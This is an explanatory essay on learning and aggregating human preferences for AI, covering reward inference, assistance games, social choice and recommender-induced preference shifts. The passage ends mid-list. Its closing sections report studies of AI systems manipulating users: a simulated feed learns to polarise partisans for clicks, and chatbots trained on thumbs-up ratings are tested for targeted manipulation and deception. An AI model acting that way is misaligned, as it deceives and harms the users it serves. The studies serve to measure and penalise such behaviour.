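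The same formula can represent the three explanations of the cup of tea. With β at 0, Harriet is indifferent, and the robot learns nothing when she presses the switch. With β at −2, she is anti-rational, and the robot becomes 88 per cent sure that she wanted it to carry on. Since β appears only multiplied by r, changing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged, so no amount of data can show which sign is right. Jeon and colleagues assume that people are approximately rational, which makes β positive.

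They also have to assume a set of options. This sometimes improves the inference. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. The choice of signal is informative too, because a person who switches a robot off when she could have corrected it probably thinks something is badly wrong. But Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine can get an unspoken set of options wrong, and Russell's account of subroutines suggests that it often would. If Harriet hasn't noticed that a robot is throwing away her letters, she isn't choosing to let it continue. Jeon and colleagues add that, with a wrong model of the person, a robot might infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

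### People who are still finding out

Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes in people's choices, but it assumes that they know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) dropped this assumption. In a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the paper's version, the human learns how good an option is by trying it, and the robot sees which option she chose but not her payoff.

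"The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit" (2019) identifies the conditions under which a robot can help a person, and shows that people who do better alone do not necessarily do better with help. An invented example shows why. Harriet chooses between two cafés, and enjoys 80 per cent of her meals at the first and 40 per cent at the second. She goes back after a good meal and switches after a bad one. On her own she ends up at the better café three-quarters of the time and enjoys 70 per cent of her meals. She would do better if she patiently kept a record of her meals. But the robot can infer from each of her decisions whether the last meal was good. It can keep the record for her and, once the difference is clear, always book the first café.

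The robot can do this only if it has an accurate model of her habit. If it assumed that each choice showed which café she preferred, it would infer that her preference changed after every bad meal. So the robot's model of her planner must include how she learns.

### How much a wrong model costs

No model of human thinking will ever be perfect, so it matters how wrong one can be before it is useless. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan compared programs given the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with programs that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Some kinds of irrationality made rewards easier to infer and others made them harder, but these differences were small compared with the errors caused by assuming the wrong kind. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a poor reward because she cannot see a better one further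 away. A program that assumes she saw both concludes that the poor reward must be nearly as good as the better one.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small error in a machine's model of a person can lead to a large error in the reward it infers. They measure the gap between the person's real policy, π*, and the machine's model of it, π̃, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The true reward parameters are θ*, and the machine picks the parameters θ̃ that make the observed actions most likely under its model.

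Their first theorem shows that where actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, a machine can be badly wrong about a person even when its model of that person's behaviour is almost right. For any model, any set of observed actions and any gap, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that gap of the model in every situation, whose most likely actions are the observed ones, and about whom the machine is badly wrong. Its squared error in θ for that person is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two possible values of θ.

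Suppose people pick a number between 0 and 1, and θ near 0 means they like low numbers. Harriet's θ is almost 0, but she has a quirk that makes her a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in a tiny band around 0.9. If the band is narrow enough, she still rarely picks from it, so the model describes her very well overall. But if the only recorded choice is 0.9, the machine infers that she likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, because the quirk has to fall on exactly the actions the machine observes.

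The second theorem is positive. It requires both policies to be strongly log-concave in θ. This means that, for every action, a graph of the logarithm of its probability against θ curves downwards everywhere, by at least some fixed amount c. The expected squared error then satisfies

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)].

The average on the right covers only situations the person gets into, so errors about situations she never meets don't add to it. A model that halves the gap also halves the bound on the error. Hong and colleagues illustrate the condition with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate even more rewarding should never make her choose vanilla. They acknowledge that this can fail, and give a simple navigation problem in which it does.

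They bound the gap itself for particular biases, although the bounds can be very loose. If a person with five possible actions discounts the future at 0.8 a step while the model assumes 0.9, and no reward exceeds 1 in size, the bound is 50, which guarantees little. The experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Many crashed because they did not allow for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and mixed it in varying proportions with a near-perfect pilot to make models of differing accuracy. The closer the model came to the real players, the more accurately it located the pad they were aiming for.

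Neither theorem contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann. Hong and colleagues set aside the question of whether the data determine a single θ, and they measure the gap at the true θ*, which a machine in use would not know. An anti-rational model could match everything Harriet does and still be very far from her real policy at θ*. The positive theorem is therefore a reason for psychologists to improve their models, but they cannot tell from a good fit to behaviour alone whether they have succeeded.

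### A house in Minecraft

These experiments all involved small problems. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell, Dragan and five colleagues described a much larger assistance game in *AssistanceZero*. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible houses the person is building. Each time either of them places or removes a block, the score rises by 1 if the change is correct and falls by 1 if it is incorrect.

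The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used learning method. The assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. It did slightly more when they rewarded it only for its own blocks, but they noted that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by stopping the human from building. Their own method separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which chooses moves by simulating what could follow. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and the program uses these predictions to look ahead. In simulation, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house, compared with 7 per cent for the best version of PPO.

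The assistant also needed a model of the human to train with, and the researchers compared eight. Two were programs that built as efficiently as they could. They finished about 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for real people, and predicted people's actual moves poorly. Programs that only imitated recordings of five people predicted moves well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with some planning. Assistants trained with the two efficient builders performed worst, which confirms on a larger scale that assuming people are rational makes an assistant less effective.

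Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their assistant with two others, modelled on the way companies train language models. One predicted the human's next move and made it for her, much as autocomplete does, and the other had also learned to imitate an expert human helper. The simulated human needed 245 actions without help, about 240 with these two assistants, and 179 with the new one. The comparison left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the full method behind most chatbots, because it was hard to apply to this task.

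Sixteen people then each built one house several times: alone, with the imitating assistant, with the new assistant and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. On average, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Several liked how it learned from corrections. After they removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove the others itself.

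The experiment answers the practical complaint that assistance games are too hard to solve at any realistic size, but it does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because the researchers always knew what people were trying to build. They assigned each house and showed it to the builder as a transparent blueprint, so they could train their models of human behaviour on both the goal and the actions, as in the first of Shah and colleagues' two methods. They never had to work out whether someone had left a wall unfinished out of tiredness, by mistake or by choice.

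Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a task, the assistant would try to help without seeing the task description, and another model would judge the result against that description. The description would replace the blueprint. This could suit programming, where hidden tests can represent the user's goal. It is harder to extend to a ranking of whole future lives, which Russell wants machines to learn from behaviour because nobody can write it down.

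## Whose preferences count, 2019 to 2024

Each assistant in the Minecraft study worked for one person, so none had to choose between people who wanted different houses. Most machines affect many people, who disagree about much more than house designs. Some critics concluded that machines should not rank people's values at all. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued that preferences were the wrong target and that designers should look for fair principles to govern machines. He had presented his ideas at several institutions, including CHAI.

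### Fair principles instead of preferences

Gabriel compares six things a machine could align with: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and moral values. He cites the 2016 CIRL paper under revealed preferences and raises three moral objections to aligning with such preferences. People want things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience. They have preferences about how other people live, including their sexuality, and some want others to suffer. And people who have had few opportunities learn to expect little, as the economist Amartya Sen pointed out, so a machine that gave them only what they seemed to want would help keep them deprived.

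Russell's definition of a preference partly answers two of these objections. Someone who harms herself out of ignorance, or who is resigned to poverty, might choose differently if she could see films of both possible lives. A machine that observes only her behaviour would still have trouble distinguishing resignation from contentment. The definition doesn't help with preferences about other people, because a ranking of whole futures covers their lives too, and a bigot could watch both films and still prefer the one in which his neighbours are miserable.

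Gabriel doesn't think that better information or reasoning would solve this, since a well-informed and perfectly logical person can still want to hurt someone. Interests are a safer target, but it can be in a society's interest to punish an innocent scapegoat. He therefore wants principles that leave people free to direct their machines within moral limits, such as John Stuart Mill's rule that people may do as they wish unless they harm others.

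Gabriel takes his approach to choosing the principles from the political philosopher John Rawls. Reasonable people hold different moral views and cannot prove them to one another. Programming one moral theory into powerful machines would therefore impose it on everyone who rejects it, even if it were true. Gabriel looks instead for principles that people could accept for different reasons. People might already agree on some, such as basic human rights. They could also find principles by asking what they would choose if they didn't know their own place in society or their own moral beliefs, as in Rawls's thought experiment of the veil of ignorance, or by debating and voting.

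He is much less hopeful about having machines continuously add up everyone's preferences. Individual preferences are often inconsistent, and a total ignores who gets what. He also cites the impossibility theorems that followed from the economist Kenneth Arrow's work, which show that any rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one violates some very mild conditions.

Gabriel admits that his proposals are unfinished. A review of 84 documents on AI ethics found that they converged on words such as "fairness" but differed on what those words required, and Africa and South America had little part in writing the documents. Rights against violence have wide support but don't determine which goals a machine should pursue. A vote on principles needs a voting rule, and the impossibility theorems may apply again there.

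### No moral code, and eight billion models

Russell had already published most of his answer in *Human Compatible*, which Gabriel cites. There he describes the differences between people as probably the easiest of the complications that humans create for machines. He repeated this in 2024, after Gardels, in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, contrasted Silicon Valley's individualism with a Chinese rule that generative AI should "embody core socialist values". Gardels's essay came out on 26 April, according to a blog post from the next day, *To which values should an A.I. be aligned?* Gardels called the essay recent when he published Russell's reply, so Russell probably replied that spring or soon after.

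Russell first clarifies what he means by "value". In ordinary speech, values help people settle moral dilemmas, but in economics and AI, value means how desirable something is, "from pizza to paradise". He intends only the technical sense, and prefers the word "preferences" to avoid confusion. He does not propose to give machines a moral code, and considers it dangerous to try, because a designer would probably get the code wrong.

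He adds that a machine can learn people's preferences without reconciling them, because it can keep a separate model of each person. *Human Compatible* describes a robot in a vegetarian household that never cooks meat there but, with its owner's permission, cooks it for the neighbours' dinner party. Keeping eight billion such models would be less work than it sounds, since people have a great deal in common and machines can share what they learn. A new robot in a Green Party household in Berkeley can assume that its owners are more likely than most Americans to be vegetarian, and correct itself if they turn out to eat meat.

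This answers the fear that one set of tastes will spread to everyone, but the models don't determine what the machine should do when people want incompatible things. To address such conflicts, Russell gives Gardels the example of an AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. If its action affects only Chinese people, their preferences decide what it does, and likewise for Americans. If it affects both, there have to be trade-offs, whoever makes them.

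A sum reflects the variety of what people want, but it is less neutral about how their wants should be combined. If someone believes that a community's traditions take precedence over individual wishes, or that some acts are wrong whatever anyone prefers, the machine counts that belief as one more preference to weigh against the others. Adding up utilities is itself a moral doctrine, so Gabriel's worry about imposing a doctrine applies to it. In *Human Compatible*, Russell openly defends a doctrine of this kind, consequentialism, which judges choices by their expected consequences. He argues that people build machines to bring about consequences and should want the consequences they prefer.

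### Why a sum, and on what scale

A robot that served only its owner would avoid trade-offs between people, but it might harm others for the owner's benefit. In Russell's example, Harriet's wedding anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting with the secretary-general, so her loyal robot, Robbie, delays the secretary-general's plane. Laws against such tricks would probably fail, because Robbie would look for loopholes or avoid getting caught. Nobody would buy a robot that cared equally about everyone, because it might tell a hungry Harriet that it was leaving to help people in Somalia. Russell concludes that Robbie needs some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to how much she paid for him, although this would give more weight to people who can afford robots.

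His reason for adding utilities comes from Harsanyi, who proved what became known as the social aggregation theorem. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms for a utility function, and so do those of an agent acting for all of them. Suppose also that the agent is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. Then the agent must rank options by a weighted sum,

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

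where u₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is her weight, and so on. The indifference condition means that W can depend only on people's utilities. A coin toss between two options gives each person the average of her two utilities, and must give the agent the average of its two values of W. Only a weighted sum (plus, at most, a constant) behaves in this way. Harsanyi avoids Arrow's result because he starts from numerical utilities, which contain more information than rankings.

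The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that an impartial agent should make them equal, but equal weights mean nothing until everyone's utilities are on the same scale. In Russell's example, Alice might value a lollipop at 1 and a pinprick at −1, or at 1,000 and −1,000. She behaves the same either way, accepting one pinprick for one lollipop, but the second scale would give her a thousand times as much influence on the sum. Arrow thought such comparisons between people were meaningless. Russell suspects that people's scales rarely differ by very large factors, and suggests comparing their brain responses, or asking how many minutes they would wait at an airport to avoid a pinprick. The waiting-time test still relies on a comparison between people, because it assumes that a minute matters equally to everyone.

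The theorem also assumes a fixed set of people, but some policies affect who will exist. Russell cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that maximising total happiness can favour a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. He thinks some fundamental axioms are missing and that people need to find them before machines advise on matters such as climate policy.

### Sadists and neighbours

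Preferences about other people cause trouble even when the scales are known. Russell divides Alice's utility into her own well-being, a, and a caring factor C_AB times Bob's well-being, b. Bob's utility has the same form, with a factor C_BA for how much he cares about Alice. The sum of their utilities is then

(1 + C_BA)a + (1 + C_AB)b.

The more Alice cares about Bob, the more his well-being counts. If Bob cares about Alice but she is selfish, the machine will tend to leave him with less than her. Russell admits this may look unfair, though in this model Bob doesn't mind.

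If Alice enjoys Bob's suffering, her caring factor towards him, C_AB, is negative and his well-being counts for less. Mild dislike from many people can have the same effect as sadism from one. Suppose eleven neighbours each have a caring factor of −0.1 towards Bob. The weight on his well-being is then 1 − 1.1, or −0.1, and a machine maximising the sum would make him worse off purely to please them.

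Harsanyi proposed ignoring preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Russell tentatively agreed, writing that designers may reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" in this case, although nine pages earlier he had written that AI researchers should definitely not decide what people's preferences ought to be.

The exception for malicious preferences also conflicts with Harsanyi's theorem. If Alice and Bob both have a caring factor of −1 and each loses one unit of well-being, each also gains one from the other's loss. Both are therefore indifferent, and Harsanyi's condition requires the agent to be indifferent too. A machine that ignored malice would count a loss of two units, so it would not be indifferent. One can restore the theorem by applying it only after removing the malicious preferences, but choosing which ones to remove then requires a criterion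 from outside the theorem.

The exception is also hard to limit to sadists. Russell shows that envy and pride have roughly the same mathematical effect as malice, since an envious person gains when someone else loses. He thinks they are much more common and drive the competition for status goods such as cars, medals and accents. A machine that ignored all such preferences would ignore part of what many people want from a career or a house.

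### A right to life

In the Noema exchange, Russell adds another limit, an upper bound on how much weight deeply held religious beliefs can have. If someone's belief requires killing you for no other good reason, he tells Gardels, "your right to life trumps their deeply held religious belief every time".

With one believer and one victim, a sum of utilities would nearly always give the same answer, because the victim loses so much by dying. Let that loss be V, and let each of n believers gain b from the killing. Summing utilities rules out the killing only while nb is less than V. If V is 1 and b is 0.001, the victim is safe from 999 believers but not from 1,001. Capping b at any level above zero doesn't change this, because the combined gains of enough believers could still exceed the victim's loss.

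Russell could reply with an argument from *Human Compatible*. To the objection that a utilitarian would kill one person for organs to save five, he answers that no utilitarian would adopt such a policy, because it would make everyone's life intolerably insecure. That works for organs because anyone could be chosen. If the belief condemns only members of a small sect, nobody outside the sect has reason to be afraid, so fear adds much less to the total harm. Ignoring malicious preferences may not help either, since the believers may bear the victim no ill will and even think they are saving his soul.

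"Every time" therefore doesn't follow from adding up preferences. It is a separate principle, and a stronger one than Russell accepted in 2019, when he wrote that people's unhappiness at a broken moral rule is a real consequence but not one "of infinite weight". Gabriel had used the word "trumps" in 2020, following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, for this idea of a right that overrides general utility, though nothing in the exchange suggests that Russell took it from him. Russell introduces the remark with "by and large" and "we'd say", so he may mean only that most people want to live under such a rule. Their wish would then be one of the preferences being added up, and the right would last only as long as enough people wanted it strongly enough.

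### When people believe different things

Russell points out that Harsanyi's theorem assumes, without stating it, that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the world. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, worked out what happens without that assumption in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017). *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with an example about a cake.

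Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27,

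so both prefer this plan. No robot with fixed weights can carry it out. If Alice has more than two-thirds of the weight, she always gets the whole cake, and if she has less than one-third, Bob does. In between, the robot always splits it.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no change would make it better for one person without making it worse for another, each judging by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell show that such a policy must multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has since observed. When the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so if they started with equal weights, Alice now has 90 per cent of the total and gets the cake. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) presented the result at a major conference in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and tested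 a simple agent that reweights people this way.

The formula works like a bet that everyone accepted in advance, and its effect compounds. If Alice assigns 60 per cent probability to each event that occurs and Bob assigns 40 per cent, then after ten independent observations her weight is about 58 times his. *Human Compatible* acknowledges that this sounds inegalitarian. Someone misled by her schooling or newspapers would gradually lose influence over the machine, even if she had as much at stake as anyone else. Critch and Russell also assume that the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree, an assumption that may suit two governments negotiating over a shared system better than billions of strangers.

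### People who exaggerate

When a robot serves several people, they may also have a reason to mislead it. In the original assistance game, the human gains by being as informative as possible, because she and the robot share the same reward function. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues including Russell and Hadfield-Menell, gave the robot several humans, each with a private reward function, and had it maximise a combination of their rewards, such as the sum. Each person still wants to maximise her own reward rather than the combination, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

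They apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Suppose a fixed rule chooses among three or more possible outcomes based on what people do, and no single person can dictate the result. Then somebody's best action will sometimes depend on what the others do, so acting honestly can't always be best for everyone. In a simulated grid, one person did best by acting honestly when the other person shared one of her tastes, and by misleading the robot when they shared none.

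Fickinger and colleagues found a partial remedy, which relies on people often having to experience the results of their own demonstrations. Suppose Harriet values curry at 0.5, pasta at 0.4 and soup at 0.1. She and two housemates each name a dish, and the robot cooks the most popular one for everybody, breaking ties at random. The others name pasta and soup. If Harriet names curry, there is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she names pasta, it wins and is worth 0.4 to her, so she pretends to prefer it. Now suppose each of them first has to eat the dish they named. Honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and pretending is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so Harriet asks for curry.

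In December, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) calculated in a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, how much direct consequences reduce the incentive to lie in a vote of this kind. With no direct consequences, people have a possible reason to lie for one-third of the ways they could value the three options. If the dish they name matters as much to them as the robot's choice, the share falls to one-ninth. Honesty is always best if the direct consequences matter enough, but they may have to matter enormously to someone who likes two options almost equally.

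The remedy fails where people lose nothing by the signals they send. The December paper gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters got it to post racist remarks in less than 24 hours.

### A hidden vote

Companies train chatbots on human judgments that take little effort to give. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, a program fits a single score to each answer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers with high scores. The method usually assumes Boltzmann rationality, treating the comparisons as if they all came from one person who sometimes chooses inconsistently. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what the scores mean when raters disagree.

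They proved that, given enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons each answer wins against the others. The program fits scores that reproduce these win rates as closely as possible, so an answer that wins more often gets a higher score, regardless of how strongly people feel.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of whose users are well off and don't need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. An invented version with three kinds of advice shows the problem. Suppose 60 per cent of the users have high incomes and 40 per cent have low incomes, and that each kind of advice is worth the following to them:

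| Advice | Value to high-income users | Value to low-income users | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview coaching | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| General scholarships | 2 | 5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Pell Grant | 1 | 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

Interview coaching beats each alternative in 60 per cent of comparisons, so it comes first on the Borda count. Ranking the options by average value, as a sum of utilities would, reverses the order.

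The low-income users have to lie about their first choice, the Pell Grant, to get their second, general scholarships. If they claim to prefer general scholarships to the Pell Grant, general scholarships beat the Pell Grant every time and interview coaching 40 per cent of the time. The Borda count for general scholarships then rises to 0.7, and the chatbot recommends them first.

Russell proposes that a machine have a separate model of each person. Such a machine could offer the Pell Grant to the students who need it, but pooled training data don't record who made which comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of possible scores for each answer, so that developers can at least see where raters disagree, though they would still have to decide what to do about it.

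By 2024 Russell was treating that decision as an open research problem. He co-wrote *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper published in April, the same month as Gardels's essay. It argues that developers should use social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to settle who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. The paper also considers training methods in which an AI system guided by a written constitution gives the feedback, and how to turn diverse preferences into a representative one. Its approach is close to Gabriel's suggestion that people debate and vote on the principles for machines, although it still starts from preferences. Later work has moved further towards Gabriel's view. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes alignment as a search for fair principles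 for taking account of people's different values.

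## Testing whether AI systems change what people want, 2021 to 2026

A rule for combining people's preferences, whether it adds them up or counts votes, takes those preferences as given. In the first chapter of *Human Compatible*, Russell claims that machines already change them. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media typically aim to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell writes that the way to do this is to change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable", rather than to learn what users like, because a feed can reliably offer predictable people things they will click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Among the consequences, he lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. In his 2020 slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with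 Artificial Intelligence*, Russell calls this the "social media catastrophe" and concludes that better AI leads to worse outcomes.

The passage contains three claims: a click-maximising system has an incentive to influence what users want, such systems learn to act on that incentive, and real users' preferences have shifted as a result. These claims are separate because a system could have the incentive and never learn to act on it, or could shift preferences without the incentive, as a side effect of showing people more of what they already like.

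Ashton and Franklin (2022) quote the passage in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, on a slide headed "Genesis of Paper". A blog post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes but questions whether any existing one does. The post argues that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would probably be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already want to click on. It adds that a feed can make someone's later clicks easier to predict by introducing them to a new channel, without changing what they want. In Russell's terms, that would be closer to a preference update than to a preference change.

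### When influence pays

An invented example shows where the incentive to change what people want comes from. Harriet clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of right-wing ones, and a feed will show her 30 posts. Showing her only left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. But suppose that seeing ten right-wing posts in a row would annoy her so much that she would then click on 70 per cent of left-wing posts. Showing her those ten first and then 20 left-wing posts would get an average of 15 clicks, one from the first group and 14 from the second. Annoying her this way gets more clicks whenever it raises her rate for left-wing posts above 55 per cent.

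Only a system that takes later clicks into account has an incentive to do this, because a left-wing post is always the better choice for the next click. Russell makes a similar point in an endnote to *Human Compatible*, where he says that a simple algorithm trained to predict clicks may not have the effect unless the company also runs A/B tests, trying several versions on users and keeping the most successful. A version that happened to make users more predictable could win such a test without anyone knowing why. He expects the effect from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a total score, provided that the system keeps track of the user's state or history. The main text of the book does not mention these conditions.

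Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, cite Russell for the concern and define it formally. They diagram the causal relationships in a feed. A recommendation affects whether the user clicks, as the designers intended. It can also affect her interests, which then affect whether she clicks on later recommendations. The system's records do not show this second route to a reward.

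Their example has two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The feed has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A realistic model therefore has to include interests that the feed cannot observe, and then allow for the feed's influence on them.

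Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system can affect the user's interests and would increase its expected reward by doing so. They say a system "exploits" user tampering if training leads it to make different recommendations from those it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on interests. The first definition describes whether the incentive exists, and the second whether a system acts on it.

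They also explain why some known remedies fail. Researchers had already studied machines that cheat by altering their own scoring rule. In a feed, the scoring rule, perhaps one point per click, stays the same while the user changes. One remedy that might carry over is to model the user's preferences at the start and reward the system according to that model, whatever she later clicks on. But if she became interested in politics for reasons of her own, the feed would still treat her as uninterested.

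### A feed that annoys its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a system would learn to exploit tampering. Their simulated feed made 30 recommendations per user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five kinds of user, the "strong left" user, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. Whenever the feed showed a partisan an article from the opposing side, she became more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a 75 per cent chance. The researchers based this rule on studies in which social media users who saw many opposing views became more polarised.

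They used a simple form of reinforcement learning that provably approaches the best possible strategy, then ran the trained system 10,000 times with each kind of user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It showed them mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, which they rarely clicked on, and mostly left-wing ones for the remaining half. With right-wing users it did the reverse. It did not do this with centrists, because its recommendations could not change their preferences. It used the same strategy on new users whose starting preferences had not appeared in training.

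This supports the claim that a system can learn to act on an influence incentive, at least where the incentive exists. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the incentive into the simulation by deciding how users would react, and they say they greatly simplified polarisation. They also compared the trained system with a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then kept to whichever source had done best. The alternative earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the harmful strategy although a safer one was nearly as good. But the result also suggests that the incentive was weak even in a simulation designed to contain it, which is consistent with the sceptical blog post. The comparison is imperfect because about a third of the random recommendations would have come from the opposing side and polarised users by accident.

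### Predicting a shift before it happens

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell worked on the same problem from the designer's side. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), they argue that before releasing a new recommender, a company should estimate how it would change its users.

Their method needs only a record of the items each user saw and the ones she chose, which a company already has. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from her history. To check the estimate, the researchers combine it with an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices, a form of Boltzmann rationality, and see how well it predicts her next choice. By training on many users, the network learns how preferences tend to change after people see particular items.

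The designer can then test a recommender before anyone uses it. The recommender picks items for a user, the network predicts what she would choose, and the program adds this predicted choice to her history and repeats the process. The designer can use many such runs to forecast where her preferences would end up.

A forecast of how a user's preferences will change does not show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare it with two baselines that they consider fairly safe, without trying to define a good change. The baselines are the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would develop if the feed showed her items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, they would know how her preferences would develop if she could see everything available and choose freely. Nobody can collect such data, so they substitute the random feed, which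 at least follows no strategy.

To apply a baseline, the researchers take the items a user chose under the new recommender and ask how much that user would have valued them with their baseline preferences. Suppose that after months on a feed, Harriet values a conspiracy video at 5 and a gardening video at 1. At the start she valued them at −2 and 3, and with a random feed she would now value them at 0 and 3. A system that maximises engagement shows her the conspiracy video. The researchers' penalised system adds the three values for each video, which gives 3 for the conspiracy video and 7 for the gardening video, so it shows her the gardening video.

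They tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences they could know exactly. Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, and all users began near the same point. In two other regions of the circle users chose less randomly, so a recommender could earn more from them there. Following a model from economics, users also drifted towards preferences that the feed would find easier to satisfy. The researchers trained recommenders that looked only at the next choice and others that considered the long term, with and without the penalty. Higher scores mean that users valued the chosen items more:

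| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next choice only, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty had the most engaged users, but it had changed their preferences so much that the items they chose had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The recommender that optimized only for the next choice shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. It had no incentive to influence them, so removing that incentive from a feed would not remove all of its influence.

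With the penalty, the long-term recommender kept users much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues say that this made engagement "slightly lower", but it fell by about 30 per cent.

These recommenders learned from the true simulated users. In practice a company would have to train and judge them on the network's forecasts, so the researchers tried that too. The forecasts ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the harmful one's score. The long-term recommender trained on forecasts without a penalty had a true total of 3.36 across the three measures, while the network's estimate was 7.17. A company could use the method to choose between two designs, but relying on it to decide whether a single design was safe would be risky.

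The random feed is also a questionable standard. In the simulation, it too shifted users' preferences, towards the opposite region from the one the other recommenders favoured. Because this shift was predictable, the random feed is not a preference-neutral process in Russell's sense, even though it has no strategy. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system serving only initial preferences would try to keep them fixed, so they combine the measures rather than rely on one. They also acknowledge that their "preferences" are only whatever explains a person's current choices, and do not capture long-term preferences. A person may start choosing different videos without changing how they rank possible future lives.

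The experiment provides a way to test whether recommenders learn to manipulate people. It is not independent evidence that they do, because the researchers say they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learner would do so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argued more generally, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning may be implicitly rewarded for influencing people.

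### Chatbots trained on thumbs up

Companies can also train chatbots on ratings from their users, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what this does to a language model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. It talked with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave its answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained it on those ratings, let it talk to users again, and repeated the process. The users came in four settings:

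- **Therapy.** The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes being encouraged.
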